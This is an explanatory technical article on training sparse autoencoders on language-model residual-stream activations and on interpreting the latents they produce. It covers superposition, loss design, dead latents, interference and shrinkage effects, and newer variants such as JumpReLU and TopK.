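# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at one token position: training them and testing what they recover

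## What one residual-stream vector contains

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes one vector from inside the model and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. Researchers use it because many of the directions seem to have a plain description, such as "French text" or "Python code". It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses anything that matches those descriptions, and the answer depends first on what the vector contains.

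### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts take their input from the vector and add their output back to it. This running vector, one for each token position, is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the plain sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added:

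x_t = e_t + Σ (outputs of earlier attention and MLP layers at position t)

Here e_t is the embedding of the token at position t, and x_t is the activation, the vector found there at a chosen layer.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have added their output. *Talking Heads* (NeurIPS 2024) describes a case where the shortage of dimensions affects behaviour. GPT-2 uses a three-dimensional subspace of its activations to index the items of a list, and it has trouble copying the right item when many items must fit in that subspace.

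There is little reason to expect any single coordinate of the vector to mean anything by itself. If one rotated the whole residual stream and applied matching rotations to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model's behaviour would not change. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions that mix many coordinates.

Attention is the reason that the vector at one position concerns more than one token. An attention head assigns a weight A_tj to each position j, forms a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at position t:

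added to x_t = W_O Σ_j A_tj W_V x_j

W_V and W_O are learned matrices. In the models discussed here, the attention weights are zero for every later position, so x_t depends only on tokens 1 to t. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on this property to reconstruct a prompt from a model's vectors. In the sentence "The duck sat on the capybara.", the vector at the full stop begins as the embedding of a full stop. A few layers later, it may also contain information copied from earlier positions about a duck, a capybara and the act of sitting.

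How much of the earlier text can be recovered from one position appears to depend on the token there. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) pooled a single token's vectors from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Across models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation marks and worst from nouns. Because the method combines all layers, the vector at any one layer could hold less. The trained decoder's knowledge of English also helps it guess the text. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the activations of chosen tokens in GPT-2 to zero and reached a compatible hypothesis, that information about the first sentence moves to that sentence's full stop within the first four layers.

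*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different input texts lead to different internal representations, and reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the proof concerns the final representation at the last token position and assumes real-valued numbers, whereas actual models compute with finite precision. Even if injectivity holds exactly, it is a weak guide to what a model does. The vectors for two prompts could differ only in a far decimal place that no later layer responds to, so a vector may determine the entire prompt while later layers can use only a small part of that information.

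### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, though the field has no settled definition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) count a property as a feature only if most humans would recognise it. This is convenient for experiments but excludes properties that the model represents and people have no word for.

On the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes features by adding up vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it in its simplest form:

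x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature i, and the coefficient aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Most coefficients are zero on any given input. The hypothesis concerns only how the activation represents features, not how the model computes them. Under the hypothesis, the model may use any amount of nonlinear computation to determine whether a text is in French, but it records the result by adding a multiple of one direction. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near the vector for "queen".

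Researchers long used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for two claims without separating them. One is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. The other is that every feature occupies a single dimension. Chris Olah distinguished the two in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels and colleagues argue against the second claim. For example, if a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, one continuous feature describes the days of the week better than seven separate ones. Olah regards addition and scaling as the deeper property, and a feature with several dimensions can have that property. However, a method that returns a list of single directions will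 describe such a feature in pieces.

### Superposition and interference

The formula doesn't limit the number of features. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more than n features by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This is called superposition.

Two counting arguments suggest that language models need superposition. Gurnee and colleagues observe that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 5 million neurons and can probably recall facts about more people than that. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder that found 13 million features in a version of its model Claude, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah took this to suggest that at least a hundred times more features remained unfound. Both arguments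 assume that each person or café has its own feature. If the model instead represents a café by combining more general features, it needs fewer of them, and nobody has a list of a trained model's features to check the count against.

Overlap has a price, and the dot products of the directions fix it. To read off the strength of feature i, take the inner product of the vector with vᵢ:

⟨x, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩

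The first term is the value we want, and the sum is interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times its inner product with vᵢ to the reading. If "goose" is present at strength 1, "duck" is absent, and their directions have an inner product of 0.3, the reading for "duck" is 0.3 instead of 0.

In a high-dimensional space, two features usually interfere with each other only slightly. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical inner product of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. With 50 other features active at strength 1, their interference partly cancels and amounts to roughly √50 × 0.016 ≈ 0.11, which is small beside a signal of 1. With 10,000 active features it would be about 1.6, more than the signal. Interference therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.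 The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower limit. For m unit directions in n dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of distinct directions add up to at least m(m − n)/n.

Sparsity also helps a nonlinear decoder recover features that share a dimension. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, by giving the first the direction +1 and the second the direction −1. Each feature is on (1) or off (0), independently, with probability p of being on. The decoder takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second, which is exactly right whenever at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand when p = 0.01. A purely linear decoder explains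 only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can therefore fail to find a feature that a nonlinear part of the model recovers almost perfectly.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. When only one of two overlapping features is active, the model has to distinguish a strong signal from a weak one, which a nonlinearity with a threshold does well. When both are active, it has to distinguish two features at normal strength from one at exaggerated strength, which is much harder. As the probability p that a feature is active falls, the hard case becomes rarer in proportion to p², while the benefit of representing the feature falls only in proportion to p. Overlap therefore works well for rare, unrelated features but poorly for features that often occur together.

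The idea took its present form in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They generated artificial features, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and trained the network to recover them:

h = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, b is a learned offset, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With 20 features of varying importance and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were usually active. As they became rarer, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other arrangements. In two dimensions, five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Because the experimenters had made the features,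 they could verify superposition directly in the columns of W. The same check isn't possible in a trained language model, where W is unknown, and the experimenters said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Storing, computing and binding

Superposition in the residual stream stores features that earlier layers have already computed. For example, once a layer has computed that the text mentions a duck, the stream holds that information until a later layer uses it. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this from computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more new features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many calculations. The dot products above give the interference in storage. In computation, the neurons' nonlinearities add interference that researchers understand less well. In a simple case, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues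 could compute the absolute values of more features than they had neurons.

Representing features also takes fewer dimensions than computing them. Shi and colleagues report a theoretical result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on yes-or-no features: the number of dimensions needed to represent m features grows only with the logarithm of m, whereas a network able to compute every task in a specified family with m outputs needs a width that grows at least about as fast as the square root of m. A layer can therefore pass along far more features than a layer of the same width could compute. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream analyzes the features the model has stored and gives no direct evidence of how the MLP layers computed them.

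Binding is a different problem again. It means recording which features belong together, for example which person lives in which city. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate it with a duck perched on a capybara. Under the plain linear formula the vector for this scene is

x = v_duck + v_capybara + v_perching

and the vector for a capybara perched on a duck is the same sum in another order. Addition has no order, so the two vectors are identical. More dimensions would not help. Even if all three directions were exactly perpendicular and one could read every coefficient without error, the vector would still lack the fact of who is on top. Interference blurs information that is present in the sum, whereas here the sum never contained the information.

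A model that can answer "Which animal is underneath?" must represent which animal is on top of the other. It might use different directions for a duck on top and a duck underneath, or it might spread the relation across the vectors at several token positions, so that no single vector contains it.

A network could instead have a separate feature for each combination. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. If a network has features for colours and features for shapes, then a red circle beside a blue square gives the same sum as a blue circle beside a red square. A network with one unit for "red circle" and another for "blue square" can distinguish the scenes, but it needs a unit for every pair. A linear probe for "red" would still succeed on this second network by adding up the units for red things, although the network has no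 feature for red. So a researcher can find a direction that tracks a concept and still be wrong about which features the model uses.

### From active latents to the model

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the vectors from one layer and applies it to the vector at the full stop after "The duck sat on the capybara". Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has its own direction in the dictionary. Three latents are active, which the researcher has labelled "duck", "capybara" and "sitting". They could correspond to three features that the model stores in superposition and the autoencoder has separated, as the labels suggest. But the "duck" latent might respond only to a duck that sits on something, in which case its direction represents a combination that the model has bound together. It might also be a dictionary artefact, produced by the autoencoder's objective, size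 or training data and matching no variable of the model.

These readings call for different evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. The weakest is that some decoder can predict the feature from the activation. A stronger claim is that the method has found the direction along which the model stores the feature. Still stronger claims are that the model behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. The strongest is that an explanation in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The list of active latents that an autoencoder returns for one token position does not indicate which of these claims is justified, so it leaves open what we can infer about the model.

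## Training an L1 sparse autoencoder on residual-stream activations

An L1 sparse autoencoder has a single hidden layer, whose units are the latents. Its encoder turns an activation x of n numbers into m latent values, where m is usually several times n, and its decoder turns the latent values into an approximation x̂ of the activation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early and detailed application to a language model, write the two steps as

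f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each latent has a row in the encoder matrix W_e, which determines the activations it responds to, and a direction dᵢ in the dictionary, which it adds to the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most latents can be inactive. The vector b_d represents what all activations have in common. The entries of b_e set how strong a match each latent needs before it becomes active.

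### The loss

Training adjusts these numbers to minimise the average, over many activations, of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, with a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses.

Without the L1 penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly using a dictionary that contains no information about the model. Suppose it has twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and its dictionary consists of every coordinate axis and the opposite of every axis. Since ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) = xᵢ, the reconstruction is perfect for any activation. The penalty discourages this solution. If one feature is active at strength 1 in a random direction of a 512-dimensional stream, the values of the axis latents add up to about 18, while a single latent that points along the feature can reconstruct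 it with a value of 1.

Researchers want few active latents, which means a low L0, but L0 is hard to minimise with gradient descent. It stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. Even with a fixed dictionary, finding the best code with at most k active latents is NP-hard, as Mendoza-Smith (2026) points out in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers can minimise the sum of the latents' values instead, because it falls smoothly as latents approach zero.

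The loss as written has a loophole. If a latent's value halves while its direction doubles in length, the product fᵢdᵢ stays the same and so does the reconstruction, but that latent's penalty halves. Repeating this would shrink the penalty almost to nothing without making the code any sparser. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group therefore keep every direction at length 1. A simple way is to reset the lengths after each training step, but then the optimiser has counted on a change that the reset cancels. Bricken and colleagues found that removing the part of the gradient parallel to each direction before the step lowered the loss by a small but real amount. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary and put them into the penalty:

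λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

Halving fᵢ and doubling the length of dᵢ now leaves the loss unchanged. The latent's value is then fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, and its dictionary entry is dᵢ scaled to length 1.

The encoder and decoder can also share their weights. Cunningham and colleagues tie them, so each encoder row equals the latent's direction, because they reason that the direction that detects a feature should be nearly the same as the one that defines it. Tying also halves the memory needed, and it did not reduce performance on residual-stream data. Bricken and colleagues keep the two matrices separate. In their trained autoencoders, latents with similar directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart, which reduced confusion between similar features. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and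 its direction, where 1 would mean that they coincide. The two can differ because the encoder row has to pick out the feature despite interference from others, not just point along it.

### Collecting the activations

The first step is to choose a model, a layer and a place within the layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. The stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so working on it takes less compute, and they expected to find abstract features in the middle of the model. A model can also spread one feature over the outputs of several layers, and they hoped that using the stream would partly avoid this problem because it contains the sum of those outputs. The choice of layer also affects how well the method works. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang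 and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and ran the model on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. The model's performance held up well at the first two layers, dropped markedly at the next few and then gradually improved with depth.

The researcher next runs the model over a large amount of text and saves the vector at each position. Vectors from the same document resemble each other, so a batch of consecutive tokens would be much less varied than one drawn from many documents. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages, kept 250 vectors from each and shuffled the resulting 10 billion, so that every batch mixed many passages. They used about 8 billion of these once each, because repeating data made the results worse. If the full set does not fit in memory, a program can fill a buffer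 with vectors, shuffle it, train on part of it and refill it.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) used such a buffer to train *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 autoencoders for the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They cut every document at 1,024 tokens and left out the vectors at the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The vector at the opening marker is the same for every document, because no earlier token can influence it, so including it would only have added copies of one point.

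### One position or all of them

The training set usually pools vectors from all positions, but the autoencoder encodes each vector separately, without receiving the neighbouring vectors or the position index as input. A latent can therefore respond to an earlier word only through what attention has copied into the vector.

Pooling activations across token positions gives plenty of data, since one document supplies hundreds of vectors, and it produces one dictionary that researchers can use to compare positions. However, all kinds of position then share the same latents. The loss is an average over the pooled activations, so a distinction that matters only at the end of a certain kind of prompt has little effect on the loss if such prompts are rare in the training text. The reconstruction error at that position can then be much larger than the average error.

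A researcher studying how a model answers questions may care about only one position, such as the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Training on that position alone devotes the whole dictionary to what varies there, but each prompt then supplies only one vector. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion vectors from about 40 million passages. They would have needed 8 billion prompts if they had used only the last token of each. Even 5 million vectors, the low end of what Cunningham and colleagues used, would require processing 500 million tokens if the prompts averaged 100 tokens.

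Narrow data also affects what the dictionary can contain. If every prompt ends with "Answer:", the vector b_d can take up everything the endings have in common, so no latent has to represent that an answer comes next. Near-duplicate prompts can also leave some latents dead, as Bricken and colleagues list redundant data among the causes. A researcher's labels for latents trained at one position may not hold at another.

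A common compromise is to apply a ready-made pooled dictionary to the position of interest. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this at the last token of translation prompts. Adding a single direction to the vector at intermediate layers made the model switch to English, but no set of latents reproduced the effect. They concluded that reconstruction accuracy limits what such an analysis can establish. A dictionary trained only on last-token vectors might have captured the direction, but they did not train one.

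### Normalising, sizing and training

Activations differ in length between models and layers, and this changes the effect of λ. If every activation became ten times as long, the squared error would grow a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so the same λ would have a tenth of its former influence. Templeton and colleagues therefore multiply all activations by one constant, which preserves their relative lengths and is chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. After training, one can build the constant into the weights so that the autoencoder works on the original scale, as He and colleagues did for Llama Scope.

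Dictionary size is usually given as a multiple of the number of dimensions. Llama Scope's dictionaries have 8 or 32 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or about 32,000 or 128,000. A larger dictionary can include rarer features, and Bricken and colleagues were still finding rarer latents at their largest size, 256 times the number of neurons. It also takes more computation, which grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and found that the loss fell approximately as a power of the computation used, provided that they divided it well between latents and steps. As computation increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The number of latents that gives the best loss isn't necessarily the true number of features, since a larger dictionary can also split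 one feature among several latents.

Sparse autoencoders are trained much like other neural networks. Bricken and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser, with batches of 8,192 vectors for a million steps. Lower learning rates gave better results when training lasted long enough. Several later groups initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then let the two diverge. They also increase the L1 penalty gradually over the first steps, because a strong penalty from the start could make latents stop activating before their directions had become useful.

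### Dead latents

If a latent's input to the ReLU is below zero for every activation, the latent always outputs zero and gets no gradient. Its encoder row and direction then stop changing, so it usually stays dead. Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small or training ran too long.

To fix this, they restarted these latents on activations that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that had been silent for the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. For each one, they drew an activation with probability proportional to the square of the autoencoder's loss on it, and set the latent's direction to match that activation's. The new encoder row pointed the same way but had only a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, so the latent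 responded weakly at first and did not disturb the others much. They also set its bias to zero and reset the optimiser's state for its weights. This left more interpretable latents and a lower loss, although the loss still rose sharply at each restart.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents grew with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues reported about 2% dead latents in a dictionary of 1 million, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. Going from 4 to 34 million latents therefore increased the number of live ones only from about 2.6 million to about 12 million. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. Mendoza-Smith also counts latents that never fire on a held-out set, but his had only 5,000 tokens. A working latent for a rare topic could easily never fire in a sample that small, so a share of dead latents means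 little without the sample size.

Some latents almost never activate. Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that were active on about one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and Bricken and colleagues judged the group to be an artefact of training. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents were in a very rare group, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it was a property of the model. However, when he trained an autoencoder that had to avoid this direction, a new group of rare latents formed around another one. This suggests that training produces such a group in any case and that the model's activations influence only which direction its latents share.

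### Sweeping the penalty and checking the result

The method doesn't determine λ, so researchers train several autoencoders with different values and plot L0 against the reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural level of sparsity. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse parts. The choice of λ still matters, because an L0 far from the number of features actually present can distort the learned directions.

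One measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. At 65%, the error is still roughly 59% as long as the activation measured from that average, since √0.35 ≈ 0.59. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues divide by ‖x‖² instead, so reproducing the average also raises the score. If the average accounts for half of the squared length, 65% under the first definition becomes about 82% under the second.

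A separate check is to put the reconstruction into the model in place of the activation and let the later layers run. Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47. Many papers report instead the share of the loss recovered:

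(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the loss after setting the activation to zero, which usually makes the loss much higher. If this loss were 12 in the Pythia example, the share recovered would be about 95%, even though the model was much worse. Bricken and colleagues consider their own percentages of this kind too generous for the same reason. They add that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similar percentages.

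Variance explained can fail to reflect differences that matter to later layers. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 autoencoders, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

The early studies made these choices:

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer (512 dimensions) | Mainly the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M (512 and 1,024 dimensions) | Residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (size undisclosed) |
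| Training vectors | About 8 billion, used once | 5 to 50 million, used one to three times | One pass; number undisclosed |
| Latents | 512 to 131,072 | 0.5 to 8 times the dimensions | About 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Direction lengths | Fixed at 1 | Fixed at 1 | Included in the penalty |
| Reported fit | Varied with λ and dictionary size | Perplexity from 25 to 40 at one layer | L0 below 300; at least 65% of variance explained |

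The L1 coefficients in these studies are not comparable. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 in their main interpretability tests, and Templeton and colleagues used 5, but the 5 applies only to activations scaled the way theirs were. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the vector's coordinates but summed the penalty over the latents, so with 512 coordinates, a coefficient in their loss has the same effect as one 512 times as large in a loss that sums the squared error.

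### Three directions in a plane

A small case shows how even an autoencoder with the right dictionary can misread an activation. Take three features in two dimensions, with unit directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of them have an inner product of −1/2. Let the encoder rows equal these directions and set all biases to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength a, the inputs to the latents are a, −a/2 and −a/2. ReLU sets the negative inputs to zero, so the code is (a, 0, 0), which matches the true feature strengths.

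If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading by 1/2. The inputs are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The code contains the right two features but gives each half its strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as the activation.

Doubling the encoder rows would correct the outputs for the pair but give a single feature twice its true strength. No encoder row w and bias b can make the first latent output 1 whether feature 1 is active alone, with feature 2, or with feature 3. Subtracting the first requirement from the other two gives w·d₂ = 0 and w·d₃ = 0. Since d₂ and d₃ point in different directions in a plane, w must be zero, and the latent would then output 1 for every activation. The difficulty comes from trying to undo the overlap with one linear step.

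The decoder is also ambiguous. Its three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, the codes (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1) all describe the same point, but their L1 penalties are 2λ, 3.5λ and 5λ. Adding t to each latent of the true code, (1, 1, 0), gives a penalty of (2 + 3t)λ. The third latent starts at 0 and cannot be negative, so t cannot be negative either, and the penalty is smallest at the true code.

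The code with the smallest L1 norm can differ from the true feature strengths. Suppose three features have directions that sum to zero and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from each strength gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the same activation with a smaller L1 penalty, so no method can recover the missing 0.3 from this activation alone. The simple encoder does even worse, returning (0.3, 0, 0) and losing the second feature as well.

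Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use these numbers in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* to illustrate what they call feature vanishing. In another of their examples, one feature has its own dimension and two others share a dimension in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the latent values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Ranking the latents by value would put the first feature on top, although the second is twice as strong.

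Their theory uses tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty, so interference alone causes the shrinking and vanishing in these examples. For features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, they argue that encoder rows equal to the feature directions minimise the reconstruction error. If so, even the best possible autoencoder would make these misreadings. When features are so rare that nearly every activation contains at most one, the same encoder recovers them exactly. For the other cases, they propose giving less weight to the reconstruction error in dimensions where more features overlap.

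The claim about the best autoencoder is too broad because it covers any dictionary with at least as many latents as there are features. A plain ReLU autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions can use the opposite axes described earlier to reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the feature directions cannot be the best solution if they leave any error. Most dictionaries in use are at least that large. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also caution that the idealised assumptions limit how far the result applies to language models. The arithmetic in the examples still correctly shows what a linear encoder computes when several overlapping features are active.

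### Shrinkage from the penalty

The L1 penalty reduces latent values even where nothing interferes. Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength a, and the latent for it has exactly the right unit direction. If the latent has value f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ. Setting this to zero gives

f = a − λ/2

This holds when a is greater than λ/2; for a weaker feature, the best value is zero. Lowering f slightly from a, where the reconstruction is perfect, reduces the penalty in proportion to the change but adds error only in proportion to the square of the change. The best f is therefore always below a.

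The L1 penalty reduces every feature's strength by the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share. With λ = 0.4, the reduction is 0.2, so a feature of strength 1 is recovered at 0.8, one of strength 0.3 at 0.1, and one of strength 0.15 disappears. Some reconstruction error therefore remains even with a perfect dictionary, so the error doesn't necessarily mean that features are missing.

Overlap changes the amount. For two features of equal strength a whose directions have an inner product of ρ, the same calculation gives

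f = a − λ/(2(1 + ρ))

At 120 degrees, ρ is −1/2, so each latent's value is reduced by λ, twice as much as it would be alone. This reduction occurs even with the best possible code under the penalty. If the encoder also halves the readings, as in the plane, the latent values can be even further from the true strengths. Adding λ/2 back to every value afterwards would not correct them all, because the right amount depends on which other latents are active.

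The L1 penalty also affects the learned directions, because training can lower the sum of the latent activations by merging features that occur together or by letting a specific latent absorb a general one.

### Alternatives to L1

Newer autoencoders are designed to limit the number of active latents without pulling their values towards zero. A ReLU determines both which latents are active and what their values are. Gated autoencoders use one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their values, so the sparsity penalty can apply to the selection alone.

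JumpReLU autoencoders give each latent a learned threshold θ. The latent outputs its input unchanged if the input is above θ, and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose interference often gives a latent an input of 0.3 when its feature is absent, while the feature itself gives an input of 1. An ordinary ReLU latent needs a bias of −0.3 to output 0 in the first case, and this lowers its output in the second case to 0.7. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.3 outputs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

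JumpReLU autoencoders are often trained with a penalty on L0 itself. For one feature, the loss is then (a − f)² plus a fixed penalty λ if f is above zero. The penalty is the same for any active value, so the best active value is a, without shrinkage, and activating the latent lowers the loss when a² is greater than λ. The jump at the threshold again has no ordinary gradient, so training uses an approximation that spreads the jump over a narrow band. For their Qwen3 autoencoders, He and colleagues set the width of this band to 0.001. They trained with target L0 values of 80 and 160, increased the penalty over the first 2,000 steps and used batches of 20,480 tokens.

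TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. They keep the k largest latent inputs for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. A comma and a dense technical phrase therefore get the same number of latents. A latent can also be set to zero because other latents are stronger, even if its own input hasn't changed. BatchTopK shares the total budget across a batch, so some activations can have more active latents than others. It then estimates a threshold for later use on single activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK improves reconstruction over TopK, but comparing it with JumpReLU on one Gemma model gave mixed results for the model's predictions.

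An autoencoder can be trained as one type and then converted to another. He et al. trained the Llama Scope autoencoders with TopK, starting with a large k and reducing it over the first tenth of training. After training, they replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that leaves k latents active on average, which converted the autoencoders to JumpReLU.

None of these changes removes the interference in the 120-degree example. With k = 2, a TopK autoencoder keeps the inputs 1/2 and 1/2 and still reads both features at half strength. A method that encodes in several steps can do better. Matching pursuit, one of the methods Mendoza-Smith tests, selects the direction with the largest inner product, subtracts what it explains and repeats the search on the remainder, refitting all selected values each time. If it considers only positive matches, it selects d₁ and d₂ in two steps and returns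 the correct values, 1 and 1. Bricken and colleagues had tried classic methods of this kind but had reason to avoid them, because a powerful search might recover features that the model's own layers cannot read, whereas a linear step followed by ReLU resembles what an MLP does.

The large dictionaries released in 2025 and 2026 have mostly moved away from L1. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, from 2024, used ReLU with L1. Qian and Scherrer report that Gemma Scope 2 (2025), for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU and that Qwen-Scope (2026) uses TopK. He and colleagues (2026) describe autoencoders for Qwen3 that use JumpReLU with the L0 penalty. The main argument for the change is better reconstruction at a given L0, which does not guarantee that the latents have clearer meanings. Cui and colleagues cite an evaluation on words with several senses in which ReLU autoencoders were still competitive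 with JumpReLU and TopK ones.

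## Reading the features active at one token position

A researcher can use a trained autoencoder to list the latents active at one position in a prompt. This takes a single pass through the encoder. Most of the work is finding out what each latent responds to.

### Encoding one vector

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. To read the last position, "gave", in Pythia-70M, we can encode the vector there with their autoencoder for this model. It has 32,768 latents, 64 for each of the stream's 512 dimensions, and keeps only the 32 largest values. This gives a list of up to 32 active latents with their values, and all the others are zero. On a million test tokens, the values for one vector added up to 66.5 on average, or about 2 per active latent.

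A latent's value depends on how the autoencoder scales activations, so a 2 in one dictionary does not correspond to a 2 in another. Within one list, a large value means a large contribution to the reconstruction, but the latent may still have little effect on the model's next word. Some latents have high values at a large share of positions, so it helps to note how often and how strongly each latent is active in ordinary text.

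The researcher should also record the reconstruction error, x − x̂, because the list omits whatever the error contains. For Pythia-70M, the error averaged 9.7% of the variance, and running the model on the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.565. The size of the error is a poor guide to its importance. In Lawson and colleagues' autoencoder for Llama 3.2 3B, the error was 29.9% of the variance and the loss rose by 0.347. For Gemma 2 2B, the error was smaller, at 21.0%, but the loss rose more, by 1.483. These figures are averages, so they do not show the error at the token "gave".

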